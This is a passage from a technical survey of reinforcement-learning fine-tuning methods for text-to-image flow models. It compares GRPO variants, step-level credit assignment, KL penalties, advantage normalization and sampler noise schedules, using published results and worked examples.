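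The gains carried over to some new cases. A model trained on 60 kinds of object reached 0.90 on prompts about 20 other kinds, up from 0.64. Training on groups of two to four objects raised accuracy at drawing five or six objects from 0.13 to 0.48.

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests whether the model learned to compose scenes. Zhang and Liu generated 32 images per prompt with both the original and the tuned model. If the original already gets a prompt right once in eight tries, training may only have made an existing ability more reliable. They required exact object counts, so their scores are lower than the official ones.

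| Skill | Original, one image | Original, best of 32 | Tuned, one image | Original images needed to match one tuned image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 5 |
| Colours on two objects | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 8 |
| Relative position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | more than 128 |

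Given enough attempts, the original model could already do nearly everything in the first four skills. But it failed all 32 tries on 31 of the 100 relative position prompts, and the tuned model solves those 31 prompts 93% of the time.

This is surprising, because the model can learn from a group only what its images differ in. GenEval's training reward gives no partial credit for position, so a group in which every image gets the position wrong contains no information about position. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, 79% of groups of 24 images contain no successes. Zhang and Liu propose that because all prompts share one network, successes on easier position prompts train it to attend to words like "left of", which helps on prompts it had never solved. They did not measure whether the updates for different prompts point the same way, so this remains a hypothesis.

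Their own smaller training runs fit it only partly. After 78,000 images of training on position prompts alone, accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.53 when both objects had appeared in training, and from 0.17 to 0.40 when neither had. If the model had simply learned what "left of" means, the two final numbers should be closer. However, each run used only one random seed.

### Learning from rough images

Liu and colleagues generated the training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, and used 40 for evaluation. This made training more than four times faster on all three tasks and did not lower the final reward.

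With ten steps, the stochastic sampler produces images with blurred details and shifted colours. This does little harm because the advantage depends only on how the images in a group compare with each other, and they all have the same kind of defects. Training on these images worked even with PickScore, a reward that is sensitive to image quality.

Cutting the steps to a quarter cuts the compute for each image to about a quarter, which by itself accounts for most of a fourfold speedup. The toy model from the previous section predicts a further benefit, since fewer noise draws share each score, but there is little sign of it here. Going down to five steps did not consistently help and sometimes slowed training.

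### With and without the KL penalty

The effect of the KL penalty barely shows in the rewards but is visible on DrawBench, a set of general prompts on which Liu and colleagues measured image quality with DeQA and human preference with ImageReward.

| Reward used in training | KL penalty | Score on that reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | | 4.07 | 0.87 |
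| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

An object detector doesn't measure image quality, so training on its reward without the penalty made the images worse. PickScore does measure quality, and training on it without the penalty reduced variety instead. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty does more than stop training early, because the penalized model eventually reaches the same reward without losing quality.

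Zhang and Liu examined how training without the penalty had changed the GenEval model. Nearly every image had the same pale background. The model had also become worse at some prompts. Its accuracy on "a white sandwich" fell from 28% to 3%, whereas the penalized model got it right 84% of the time. But the penalty also preserves behavior that the reward counts as wrong. For "a purple bear", the original model draws a toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear and marks wrong. The penalized model still draws the toy, while the unpenalized one draws an animal and passes every time.

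Even with the penalty, fine-tuning makes the images somewhat less varied. Zhang and Liu measured how much eight images for the same prompt differed from each other, and the average difference fell by a third. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because images that get a prompt wrong can differ in more ways than images that get it right.

Xue and colleagues found that the penalty made little difference and left it out. Their results on FLUX suggest that something else is needed in its place. Training on HPS alone raised the HPS score from 0.304 to 0.372, but GenEval fell from 0.659 to 0.561, and the images looked "oily". When they added a second reward for how well the image matches the prompt, HPS reached only 0.343, but GenEval rose to 0.687. Different seeds still tended to give similar images after training.

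### Should the advantage be divided by the standard deviation?

Dividing by the standard deviation in step 3 has attracted more criticism than any other part of the formula. With pass/fail rewards, if the model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with large groups, dividing by it multiplies the value of any small improvement in p by 1/√(p(1−p)). This factor is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 4.6 when it succeeds 5% or 95% of the time. Training therefore maximizes 2 arcsin √p for each prompt instead of p.

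This isn't obviously bad. Extra weight on a prompt with a 5% success rate seems useful for learning rare skills, but it is harder to defend at 95%, where there is little left to gain.

Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, argue that the bias is worse for images, where rewards are often continuous and the scores within a group differ less. They subtract the mean without the division. Their results are weak evidence about the division itself, because they also dropped clipping and guidance, and because the exact form of the loss mattered less in their experiments than how they estimated probabilities.

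Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute reward hacking to dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Preference models often give nearly equal scores to similar images, and the division turns these small differences into large advantages, which they call "illusory advantage". When they trained FLUX on two such models, one made the images oversaturated and the other made them unnaturally dark, while the scores kept rising.

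To fix this, they replace the score with a win rate. A judge model compares every pair of images in the group, and an image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. On their own 600-prompt benchmark, the model trained with win rates scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 for the best model trained with an ordinary reward and 61.3 for the untuned model.

Win rates give near-ties as much weight as clear differences. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however similar the images are. The method therefore depends on the judge comparing similar images more accurately than a scoring model does. Wang and colleagues also used a different model as the judge, one that reasons before answering, so some of the gain may come from the judge rather than the pairwise format.

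*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) replaces the standard deviation with an L_p norm with p below 2, which gives smaller updates to groups in which no image stands out. With p = 1, a group of four images with one standout gets an update about 15% larger than a group split evenly between good and bad. But any norm shrinks in proportion to the rewards, so the group scaled down tenfold in the earlier example would still get the same advantages as the original.

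In experiments on language models, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward was a noisy preference model, and made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. If this carries over to images, the division should do more harm with PickScore than with GenEval.

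With several rewards, leaving out the division can keep a model from learning one of them. *GDPO* (2026) trained small language models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the format without the division, but with it 76% of outputs were correctly formatted. DanceGRPO normalizes each reward separately and adds up the advantages, so that a reward on a small scale still affects training.

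The released Flow-GRPO code doesn't quite follow the published formula. According to Lee and colleagues, it subtracts each group's own mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A group with nearly equal scores therefore gets small advantages if scores vary more across the rest of the batch. Some of the criticism thus applies more to the published formula than to the released code.

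Other researchers keep the formula and change which images go into the group. *Expand and Prune* (2025) reports that a large share of the rewards in a group usually lie close to the mean. Those images take as much compute to generate as the others but, like the third image in the group of four, contribute little to the update. Xue and colleagues had already tried generating up to 256 images per prompt and training only on the eight best and eight worst. The model improved faster per update, but the extra images made sampling so inefficient that they made the method optional.

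Bu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGRPO*, choose the prompts instead. They generated one image for each candidate prompt with the deterministic sampler and used the image's score to measure the prompt's difficulty. Training on the easiest prompts made the model much worse, and training on the hardest was barely better than training on randomly chosen ones. Prompts of medium difficulty gave clear gains, so the method picks whichever prompt scores closest to a running average of recent rewards.

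AdaGRPO also adds a second advantage, which compares each image with that running average. Bu and colleagues consider it a mistake to reward an image for beating its group when it is still below the model's usual standard. This argument is less convincing, because a low score on a hard prompt may mostly reflect the prompt, and the best image in such a group is still the one to learn from. The second advantage also restores the variation between prompts that subtracting the group's mean removes, although choosing prompts near the average keeps that variation small.

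## From mid-2025: restricting random noise to chosen steps

A stochastic sampler can add noise at only some steps. If several images start from the same noise and only one later step is random, any difference between their rewards must come from that step. From mid-2025, several research groups used this fact to attribute rewards more precisely than Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which give every denoising step of an image the same credit.

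### Measuring how much each step's noise matters

In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how much image scores vary when only one step adds noise. For each of 200 prompts, they generated groups of 24 images with a sampler that was deterministic except at one chosen step, then calculated the standard deviation of the PickScore scores within each group. They repeated this for other steps. The scores varied most when the noise came in the first three steps, and hardly at all when it came in the last three of the nine they plotted.

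The measurement doesn't prove that late steps matter less to an image. For small amounts of noise, the spread in reward caused by step k is about

spread_k ≈ s_k |g_k|

where s_k is the width of the step's Gaussian and g_k is the gradient of the final reward with respect to the state after that step. Flow-GRPO's sampler adds much more noise early on. He and colleagues found that the spread in reward followed the noise level closely. If the two were exactly proportional, a push of fixed size would change the reward equally at any step, and the decline would come entirely from the sampler's settings.

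### Branching from a shared state

To train with this idea, TempFlow-GRPO branches the trajectory at each step in turn:

1. Run the deterministic sampler from the starting noise to the state x_k.
2. Take one stochastic step from x_k several times, with different noise each time. This gives several children of the same state.
3. Finish each child with the deterministic sampler and score the image.
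4. Turn the scores into advantages and use them to update step k only.

Suppose two starting noises, A and B, each have three children at the same step. The table compares two ways of calculating the advantages.

| Child | Reward | Advantage among all six | Advantage among siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | −1.22 |
| A3 | 0.88 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| B1 | 0.60 | −0.94 | 0 |
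| B2 | 0.66 | −0.47 | 1.22 |
| B3 | 0.54 | −1.42 | −1.22 |

Comparing all six images mostly compares A with B. A2 gets a positive advantage although its noise draw made the image worse than its siblings, and B2 gets a negative one although its draw helped. Comparing only siblings removes the effect of everything they inherited from the shared prefix. A's children also share the centre of the Gaussian they were drawn from, so the update moves that centre towards the noise of A3 and away from the noise of A2, while A1 has no effect.

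In the expanded conference version, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) compare siblings by default. They use four starting noises with six children each, matching Flow-GRPO's group size of 24. In their tests, more starting noises sped up early training, while more children per noise gave better results later.

Sibling comparison makes dividing by the standard deviation riskier, because siblings' scores barely differ at late steps. In *E-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that noise at late steps changed the reward about as little as adding 10% random noise to a finished image. A late step's advantages may therefore mostly reflect the reward model's errors.

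TempFlow-GRPO reduces this problem by multiplying each step's loss by the width of its noise, scaled so that the weights average 1. With ten equal steps, the step at t = 0.9 counts nine times as much as the one at t = 0.1. The paper considers using the measured spread in reward instead, but rejects it on the grounds that keeping a running estimate for every step would be unstable and complicated.

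After 3,800 updates, TempFlow-GRPO had raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score to 0.97, compared with 0.88 for Flow-GRPO. It reached 0.95 in about 2,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO needed about 5,600. Training on GenEval lowered the model's PickScore by about the same amount, 0.23, with both methods.

More precise attribution explains only part of the gain. At 1,200 updates, He and colleagues credit the noise weights with about 10 points on GenEval, branching with about 5 and sibling comparison with 2. The noise weights need no branching and no extra computation. The components were added one after another, so the split may depend on the order.

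On PickScore, the method beat Flow-GRPO by about 1.7% when Flow-GRPO divided by the whole batch's standard deviation, as in its released code. The margin was only 1.0% when Flow-GRPO divided by each group's own standard deviation, as in its published formula. Flow-GRPO therefore worked better with the published formula, at least in this case.

Comparing the methods by number of updates also leaves out a difference in computation. Flow-GRPO uses 240 network evaluations to generate 24 images in ten steps each. Branching at every step produces about ten times as many finished images. Many of these need only a few steps after the branch, so He and colleagues estimate that sampling takes about 4.5 times as much computation as in Flow-GRPO, while training takes the same amount per iteration. Even so, at higher resolutions TempFlow-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final performance in a third to a half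 of the total training time.

### One noisy step or a short window

*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) keeps several noisy steps but confines them to a window. By default, the window covers four consecutive steps out of 25, and a deterministic sampler handles the steps before and after it. The window starts at the noisiest steps and moves one step later every 25 training iterations. Each image gets one ordinary group-relative advantage, which applies to all four steps in the window, so the method still doesn't separate their contributions to the reward, though there are now four steps to distinguish instead of 25.

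On FLUX, DanceGRPO trained on 14 of its 25 steps and took 291 seconds per iteration, while MixGRPO took 149 seconds. When Li, Cui and colleagues limited DanceGRPO to four steps, it was as fast as MixGRPO, so the speedup comes from training on fewer steps rather than from removing noise.

Removing the noise from the untrained steps still improves the result. In the closest comparison, where both methods train on only the first four steps, MixGRPO reached an HPS score of 0.354, compared with 0.333 for DanceGRPO, which still adds noise at the other 21. Moving the window of trained steps during training raised MixGRPO's score to 0.367, and a cleaner stochastic sampler raised it to 0.369. DanceGRPO with all 14 training steps scored 0.356.

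Deterministic steps also allow a faster, second-order ODE solver, which can finish the image after the window in fewer evaluations. With the window fixed at the start, eight evaluations per image were enough, an iteration took 83 seconds, and the HPS score was 0.357. Using the faster solver before the window spoiled the images, because the window's noise amplified the solver's errors.

*G²RPO* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025), also called Granular GRPO, returns to a single noisy step but varies how the images are completed after it. The method takes 12 children from one state and finishes each of them three times: with all the remaining steps, with every second step, and with every third. The three images look alike overall but differ in detail, and the reward model can rank the children differently depending on which completions it scores. The method calculates the 12 advantages separately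 for each kind of completion, then adds up each child's three advantages. A child with advantages of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1 gets 1.2 in total. If 12 steps remain, the three completions take about 22 evaluations per child instead of 12.

Their experiments on FLUX separate the effect of the single noisy step from that of the extra completions. The second set of runs added CLIP score, a measure of how well an image matches its prompt, as a training reward.

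| Method | HPS, trained on HPS | HPS, trained on HPS and CLIP | ImageReward, trained on HPS and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.305 | 0.305 | 1.040 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 0.331 | 1.128 |
| MixGRPO | 0.378 | 0.363 | 1.436 |
| One noisy step, one completion | 0.376 | 0.372 | 1.421 |
| One noisy step, three completions | 0.385 | 0.376 | 1.483 |

Most of the improvement over DanceGRPO comes from making most steps deterministic. Replacing MixGRPO's window with one noisy step improves one of the three measures and slightly worsens the other two, while the extra completions improve all three. The extra completions also seem to make the model less sensitive to the number of sampling steps. With ten steps instead of 50, G²RPO's HPS score rose slightly, from 0.376 to 0.378, while MixGRPO's fell from 0.363 to 0.358.

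MixGRPO's own tests also suggest that unclear attribution is not the main obstacle, since the narrowest window, where attribution should be clearest, scored worst. The HPS score was 0.359 with a window of one step, 0.362 with two, 0.367 with four and 0.370 with six. But a narrower window also trains on fewer steps per image, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of clearer attribution from the effect of less training.

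### Branching more than once

In *BranchGRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea at several steps, so the trajectories form a tree. They start from a single noise sample and split every trajectory in two at steps 0, 3, 6 and 9 of 20, which gives 16 finished images. Because the images share early steps, each needs about 13.7 network evaluations on average instead of 20.

BranchGRPO gives each intermediate state a value by averaging the rewards of the images generated from it, then normalizes these values across all states at the same depth. Suppose A and B in the earlier example are two children of one earlier state instead of starting noises. Their values are 0.84 and 0.60, so the earlier step gets advantages of +1 and −1. The later step gets the advantages in the "among all six" column, because the normalization covers both families. B2 is therefore still penalized for a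 helpful draw. The inherited difference doesn't depend on B2's own noise, so its effect averages out over many images, but it adds variance that comparing siblings would remove.

BranchGRPO's default version also keeps adding noise between and after the splits. After the last split, each child goes through ten more noisy steps and ends in a single image, so a difference between two siblings comes from both the split and the later noise. The later noise matters less for early splits, because each child's value averages up to eight images.

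*TreeGRPO* (Ding and Ye, 2025) builds a tree that branches only inside a window of three consecutive stochastic steps. All other steps are deterministic. Each state in the window has three children, so one starting noise leads to 27 images. The window's position is random, with early steps more likely. TreeGRPO normalizes the rewards of all 27 images together to get their advantages, then works back up the tree, giving each branch the average advantage of the branches below it.

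Both methods weight these averages by how probable each branch was under the model. This is hard to justify, because the model drew the branches from that same distribution, so likely branches already appear more often and a plain average is the unbiased estimate of a state's value. Unless the code rescales the weights, one branch would also get practically all of the weight, because the log-probabilities of two random draws typically differ by about 100 in an image of 16,384 numbers. In the BranchGRPO experiments, the weighting made little difference, with an HPS score of 0.363 compared with 0.361 for a plain average.

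The savings in time are larger than the gains in reward:

| Method | Base model | Seconds per iteration | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO, in the BranchGRPO experiments | FLUX | 698 | 0.360 |
| BranchGRPO | FLUX | 493 | 0.363 |
| BranchGRPO, skipping updates at some late steps | FLUX | 314 | 0.369 |
| BranchGRPO, with most other steps deterministic | FLUX | 148 | 0.363 |
| DanceGRPO, in the TreeGRPO experiments | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 174 | 0.356 |
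| TreeGRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 72 | 0.374 |

The BranchGRPO abstract claims an improvement of up to 16% over DanceGRPO, but BranchGRPO's score of 0.369 is only 2.5% above DanceGRPO's 0.360. The 16% figure is close to BranchGRPO's margin over the untuned model, which scored 0.313.

TreeGRPO's result depends on a large tree. With eight images per tree, its HPS score was 0.327, well below DanceGRPO's. It rose to 0.354 with 16 images, 0.374 with 27 and 0.382 with 64. The 64-image version took 126 seconds per iteration, still less than DanceGRPO. Much of the benefit may therefore come from generating a larger group quickly rather than from assigning credit to individual steps. DanceGRPO had a higher ImageReward than the 27-image tree, at 1.37 compared with 1.33.

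Sharing prefixes saves the most time when groups are large. One BranchGRPO training step with 81 images took 680 seconds, compared with more than 3,500 for DanceGRPO.

### Treating several steps as one

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, group consecutive steps into chunks, a method first called Chunk-GRPO and later renamed GCPO. To estimate how often giving every step the same credit is wrong, they used the step-level judge that Liang and colleagues had trained for SPO. Of the steps the judge rated better, 37% belonged to the image with the worse final score, and of the steps it rated worse, 44% belonged to the image with the better one. If step ratings and final scores were unrelated, both figures would be about 50%. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the judge, which is less reliable on very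 noisy images.

GCPO doesn't correct these errors directly. Every step still adds noise, and every chunk gets the image's final advantage. What changes is the probability ratio. A chunk of n steps has one ratio, the geometric mean of its steps' ratios:

r_chunk = (r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n)^(1/n)

Clipping then applies to the chunk as a whole. On the first update from a batch, every ratio equals 1, so with chunks of equal size the gradient matches that of step-level GRPO. The methods differ only on later updates, when some steps' ratios have moved further than others. GCPO smooths out those differences, which may make training more stable, but it doesn't identify which step was responsible for the reward.

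The gains are correspondingly small. On HPSv3, a newer version of HPS with a different scale, untuned FLUX scored 13.80, Flow-GRPO 14.90, DanceGRPO 15.08 and GCPO 15.24. Training more often on noisy chunks raised GCPO to 15.37. The advertised gain of up to 43% matches a comparison of improvements over untuned FLUX, since GCPO's 1.57 points are 43% more than Flow-GRPO's 1.10. With fixed chunks of four steps, GCPO scored the same as DanceGRPO.

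Luo and colleagues also asked people to choose the best of three images, one from DanceGRPO and two from versions of GCPO. People chose a GCPO image 72.5% of the time, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

E-GRPO merges steps in a way that does change the attribution. It replaces several late steps with one large noisy step and makes all the others deterministic. Zhang and colleagues choose which steps to merge by entropy, which for a Gaussian step of width s in d dimensions is

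(d/2) log(2πe s²)

A longer step adds more noise and so has higher entropy. With Flow-GRPO's settings and ten equal steps, the standard deviation of the noise added at t = 0.5 is 0.22, and merging three steps raises it to 0.38. E-GRPO merges just enough steps for the entropy to pass a threshold, because too much noise would make it hard to find a good direction from a limited number of images. It then compares only images that share the same merged step.

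Merging steps addresses the problem that late branches produce images too similar to rank. It also reduces accuracy, since one velocity prediction has to cover the whole merged interval. Trained on HPS alone, E-GRPO raised FLUX's HPS score from 0.311 to 0.391, compared with 0.385 for G²RPO and 0.353 for DanceGRPO in the same table. The CLIP score fell from 0.388 to 0.355, so the images matched their prompts less well.

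### Do the late steps need training?

The papers disagree about whether training should concentrate on the early steps. Zhang and colleagues added noise at 16 steps and found that training on the first eight worked better than training on all of them. In BranchGRPO, skipping updates at some late steps gave the best result. But TempFlow-GRPO did worse when it trained on only the first four or six steps, and MixGRPO did worse when its window stayed at the start. Luo and colleagues found that training only on the noisiest chunk improved the reward more than training on later ones but became unstable after about 60 updates.

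Part of the disagreement may come from how late steps are credited. When all steps share one score, a late step's update consists mostly of noise from earlier steps, so leaving that step out of training can help. Training on a late step can still be useful if the step has its own comparison, as in TempFlow-GRPO. This doesn't explain the result in DanceGRPO, where all steps share one score but training on only the noisiest 30% of steps gave a worse model than training on all of them.

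### What isolating a step costs

A single noisy step gives clear credit only if the later steps are deterministic. The score then measures how good a child is when the current model finishes it deterministically. This suits ordinary use, because most people run flow models with the deterministic sampler. However, each training update also changes how the network behaves at later steps, so the child that scored best before the update may not be best afterwards.

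TempFlow-GRPO's theorem on credit attributes all the variation in reward to the noisy step, which is correct for a fixed starting noise. But it also attributes every improvement that depends on the network's weights to that step, although the deterministic steps use the same weights. Branching at each step in turn gives every step some training, but each update still does not account for its effect on the other steps.

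Adding noise at only one step per image also limits the improvements that training can find. Suppose a picture improves only if random noise at an early step moves a giraffe and noise at a later step repairs the background behind it. Both changes could occasionally occur in the same image if every step were noisy, but they can't if only one step is, unless the deterministic sampler repairs the background by itself.

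Isolation also doesn't extract more information from each image in the toy model with d numbers per draw and T noisy steps. Training one step takes d + 1 images instead of Td + 1, but those images train only that step. Covering all T steps takes T(d + 1) images, slightly more than the Td + 1 that train every step at once when all of them are noisy. In practice, isolation saves compute because shared prefixes reduce the compute needed to generate each image, each image needs a training pass for one step instead of T, and researchers can skip the steps that seem least useful.

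The gains these methods make over DanceGRPO are hard to judge from their own comparisons. With FLUX as the base model and HPS as the only reward, MixGRPO beat DanceGRPO by 0.006 in the MixGRPO experiments and by 0.025 in those of Zhou and colleagues. DanceGRPO itself scored 0.367 in the MixGRPO experiments, 0.353 in those of Zhou and colleagues, and 0.372 in its original paper. This range of 0.019 is as large as many of the gains over DanceGRPO in these papers.

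In the E-GRPO comparison, TempFlow-GRPO reached an HPS score of 0.382 when trained on HPS alone, but only 0.310 when trained on HPS and CLIP together, slightly below the untuned model's 0.311. The other methods all improved when trained on both rewards, so the low score probably comes from a problem with that run rather than with branching.

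## How much noise to train with when images are generated without it

Methods such as MixGRPO add noise at only a few steps, but researchers still have to choose how much to add. Training relies on this noise for exploration and for step probabilities. However, some of it can remain in the images that the reward model scores, and most people will run the tuned model without any noise.

### From too little noise to too much

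Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text rendering with several values of a, the constant that scales Flow-GRPO's noise. The reward rose slowly with a = 0.1 and faster with a = 0.7, but raising a to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Much more noise than that made the images so poor that the reward was zero and training failed.

Learning is slow at a = 0.1 because the noise drawn at the denoising steps, which the update acts on, accounts for little of the difference in reward between images. The images in a Flow-GRPO group still differ, but mostly because each starts from different noise, which the model doesn't control.

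### One scale for the noise

Flow-GRPO's sampling noise can be compared with the noise in the process that turns an image into pure noise. That process can work gradually, shrinking the image while adding fresh noise with variance 2t/(1−t) per unit of time. Reversing it exactly gives a stochastic sampler with the same noise variance. Flow-GRPO's variance is a²t/(1−t), which is a²/2 times that amount at every t, or about 0.25 times for a = 0.7.

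Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRECISE*, derive the same ratio in a different way. The score term has to remove the noise that the sampler adds, in addition to the ordinary denoising. Measured by the log signal-to-noise ratio, this extra denoising is a²/2 times the ordinary denoising. At a = 0.7, the network does about a quarter more denoising than it would with the deterministic sampler, and errors in its predictions affect the extra denoising too.

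*Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale on which 1.0 means exact reversal, so squaring a setting gives the variance relative to exact reversal. The table converts the main settings.

| Setting | Noise variance relative to exact reversal |
|---|---|
| DanceGRPO, 0.3 | 0.005 at t = 0.9, 0.045 at t = 0.5, 0.41 at t = 0.1 |
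| Flow-GRPO, a = 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Flow-GRPO, a = 1.0 | 0.5 |
| PRECISE, η = 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Sheng and colleagues, η = 1.2 | 1.44 |

DanceGRPO's constant noise is very weak while the layout is forming and comparatively strong at the end. Zou and colleagues think this is backwards, because it produces little variation in layout and damages fine detail. Flow-GRPO gained nothing from going beyond a quarter of the full amount of noise, yet the methods in the last two rows of the table use more than the full amount and work well.

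### Why Adjoint Matching uses the full amount

The argument for full noise comes from Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*. They start from what a KL penalty is supposed to achieve. Ideally, the tuned model produces each image x_0 with probability

p*(x_0) ∝ p_base(x_0) exp(r(x_0))

where p_base is the original model's distribution and r is the reward, scaled by the weight of the penalty. This keeps everything the original model could draw and shifts probability towards images with high rewards.

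Penalizing each denoising step doesn't generally lead there, because the model can't choose its starting noise x_1. For each x_1, the best it can do is shift probability among the images that this x_1 can reach. The result is

p*(x_1, x_0) = p_base(x_1, x_0) exp(r(x_0)) / E[exp(r) | x_1]

and the denominator, an average over the images the original model makes from x_1, distorts the distribution. Suppose half of all starting noises lead only to images with reward 1 and the other half only to images with reward 0. The ideal model produces the better kind 73% of the time, since e/(e + 1) = 0.73. With this objective the share stays at 50%, because no starting noise has anything better to switch to. In the extreme case of a deterministic sampler, each x_1 leads to one image, the denominator cancels the reward completely, and the optimum is the original model.

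If the finished image is independent of the starting noise, the denominator is the same for every x_1 and the problem disappears. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call a noise schedule with this property memoryless, and they use the one that exactly reverses the noising process.

A sampler's memory is easy to calculate when the "image" is a single standard normal number. The correlation between the sample at t = 0.9 and the finished sample is 0.94 with DanceGRPO's noise, 0.58 with Flow-GRPO's a = 0.7 and 0.11 with exact reversal. If the calculation starts from t = 1 and the steps are infinitely small, Flow-GRPO's schedule is memoryless too, for any a above zero, because its noise grows without limit near t = 1. This is consistent with *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026), which describes the exact-reversal schedule as a sufficient but not necessary condition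 for memorylessness. A real run has to use a finite noise value at the first of its ten steps, so some memory remains.

Unlike weaker noise, exact reversal also preserves, at the optimum, the relationship between each finished image and its noisy versions from pretraining. Only how often each image appears changes. The tuned network is therefore a proper flow model of the new distribution, so a deterministic sampler produces that distribution too.

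Both points concern the optimum of a penalized objective. DanceGRPO has no KL penalty by default, so p* is not its optimum, and Flow-GRPO raised rewards a lot with only a quarter of the noise. Adjoint Matching is also a different kind of algorithm. It propagates the reward gradient backwards along a trajectory and trains the network to match the result, so it requires a differentiable reward. The propagated quantity omits some terms that take a lot of compute and is generally not the true gradient, but the optimum is still correct. The 2026 paper extends the training loss to other amounts of noise.

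### Noise that the sampler leaves behind

The way a sampler takes a step partly explains the puzzle about noise levels. Solved exactly, the equation for every stochastic sampler in this family gives a clean image at the end, however much noise the sampler adds along the way. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO approximate the equation by computing the velocity and score at the start of each step and holding them fixed until the step ends. In *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, Wang and Yu (2025) worked out how this approximation affects the noise.

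Let x̂_0 be the clean-image estimate and x̂_1 the matching prediction of the noise, x_t + (1−t)v. A step of length h from t to t' = t − h gives

x_t' = (1−t') x̂_0 + (t' − σ_t²h/2t) x̂_1 + σ_t√h ε

The sampler removes some of the old noise and adds fresh noise ε. The state should now contain noise with standard deviation t'. Since the old and the fresh noise are independent, their variances add up to

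t'² + σ_t²h²/t + (σ_t²h/2t)²

which is always more than t'². The network then receives a noisier state than the one it expects at that time, and at the last step there is nothing left to clean up the excess.

With a = 0.7 and ten equal steps, the finished image keeps noise with a standard deviation of 0.079, relative to 1 for the starting noise, even if the network is perfect and the last step begins with the right amount of noise. With 40 steps, the remaining noise is 0.019. This is why the stochastic images looked fine to Liu and colleagues at 40 steps but not at ten. DanceGRPO's constant noise is worse because it leaves at least 0.045 however many steps the sampler takes.

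The excess noise grows quickly with a. At a = 1.5, the last of ten steps leaves excess noise of 0.20. The excess is even larger in the early steps. For example, the step from t = 0.9 to t = 0.8 should end with noise of 0.8 but ends with 1.46. Flow-GRPO's upper limit on a is therefore at least partly due to its step rule.

Leftover noise, visible as grain, is only one of the errors in a ten-step image. Any sampler that takes ten steps, even a deterministic one, uses one network prediction for each tenth of the path, which removes detail and can shift shapes and colours without adding grain. A better step rule can remove the grain, but the remaining error shrinks only with more steps or a more accurate solver.

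Liu and colleagues trained successfully on rough ten-step images, so it isn't obvious that either error should harm training. Wang and Yu's results suggest that the effect depends on the reward. With models of human preference as the reward, a cleaner sampler made training faster and the final reward higher. Wang and Yu point out that these models, trained on clean images, can misjudge noisy ones. With rewards based on detection, the cleaner sampler made training faster, but the final reward was about the same, presumably because an object detector can still count objects in a slightly noisy image.

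### Samplers that keep the noise at the right level

Three groups of researchers have proposed replacements for Flow-GRPO's step rule. Written in the same notation, all three have the form

x_t' = (1−t') x̂_0 + t'(ρ x̂_1 + √(1−ρ²) ε)

Here ρ sets how much of the predicted noise the step keeps, and fresh noise makes up the rest. Because the squares of ρ and √(1−ρ²) add up to 1, the coefficients give a total noise of t' for any ρ. Setting ρ = 1 gives the deterministic sampler, and ρ = 0 replaces all the noise. The idea comes from DDIM, an older sampler for diffusion models. The three proposals differ only in ρ:

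- In Coefficients-Preserving Sampling (CPS), Wang and Yu use ρ = cos(ηπ/2), with η between 0 and 1.
- Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, set the fresh noise to σ_t = ηt'√(1−t), which means ρ = √(1 − η²(1−t)).
- Zou and colleagues use ρ = [t'(1−t) / (t(1−t'))]^(η²/2) in PRECISE.

The table shows the share of the noise variance that is fresh after one step of length 0.1, at each method's usual setting. For comparison, the first row gives the share when Flow-GRPO's equation is solved without the error described above.

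| Sampler | From t = 0.9 | From t = 0.5 | From t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, a = 0.7, solved exactly | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| CPS, η = 0.7 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Savani and colleagues, η = 0.9 | 8% | 41% | 65% |
| PRECISE, η = 1.5 | 84% | 60% | 84% |

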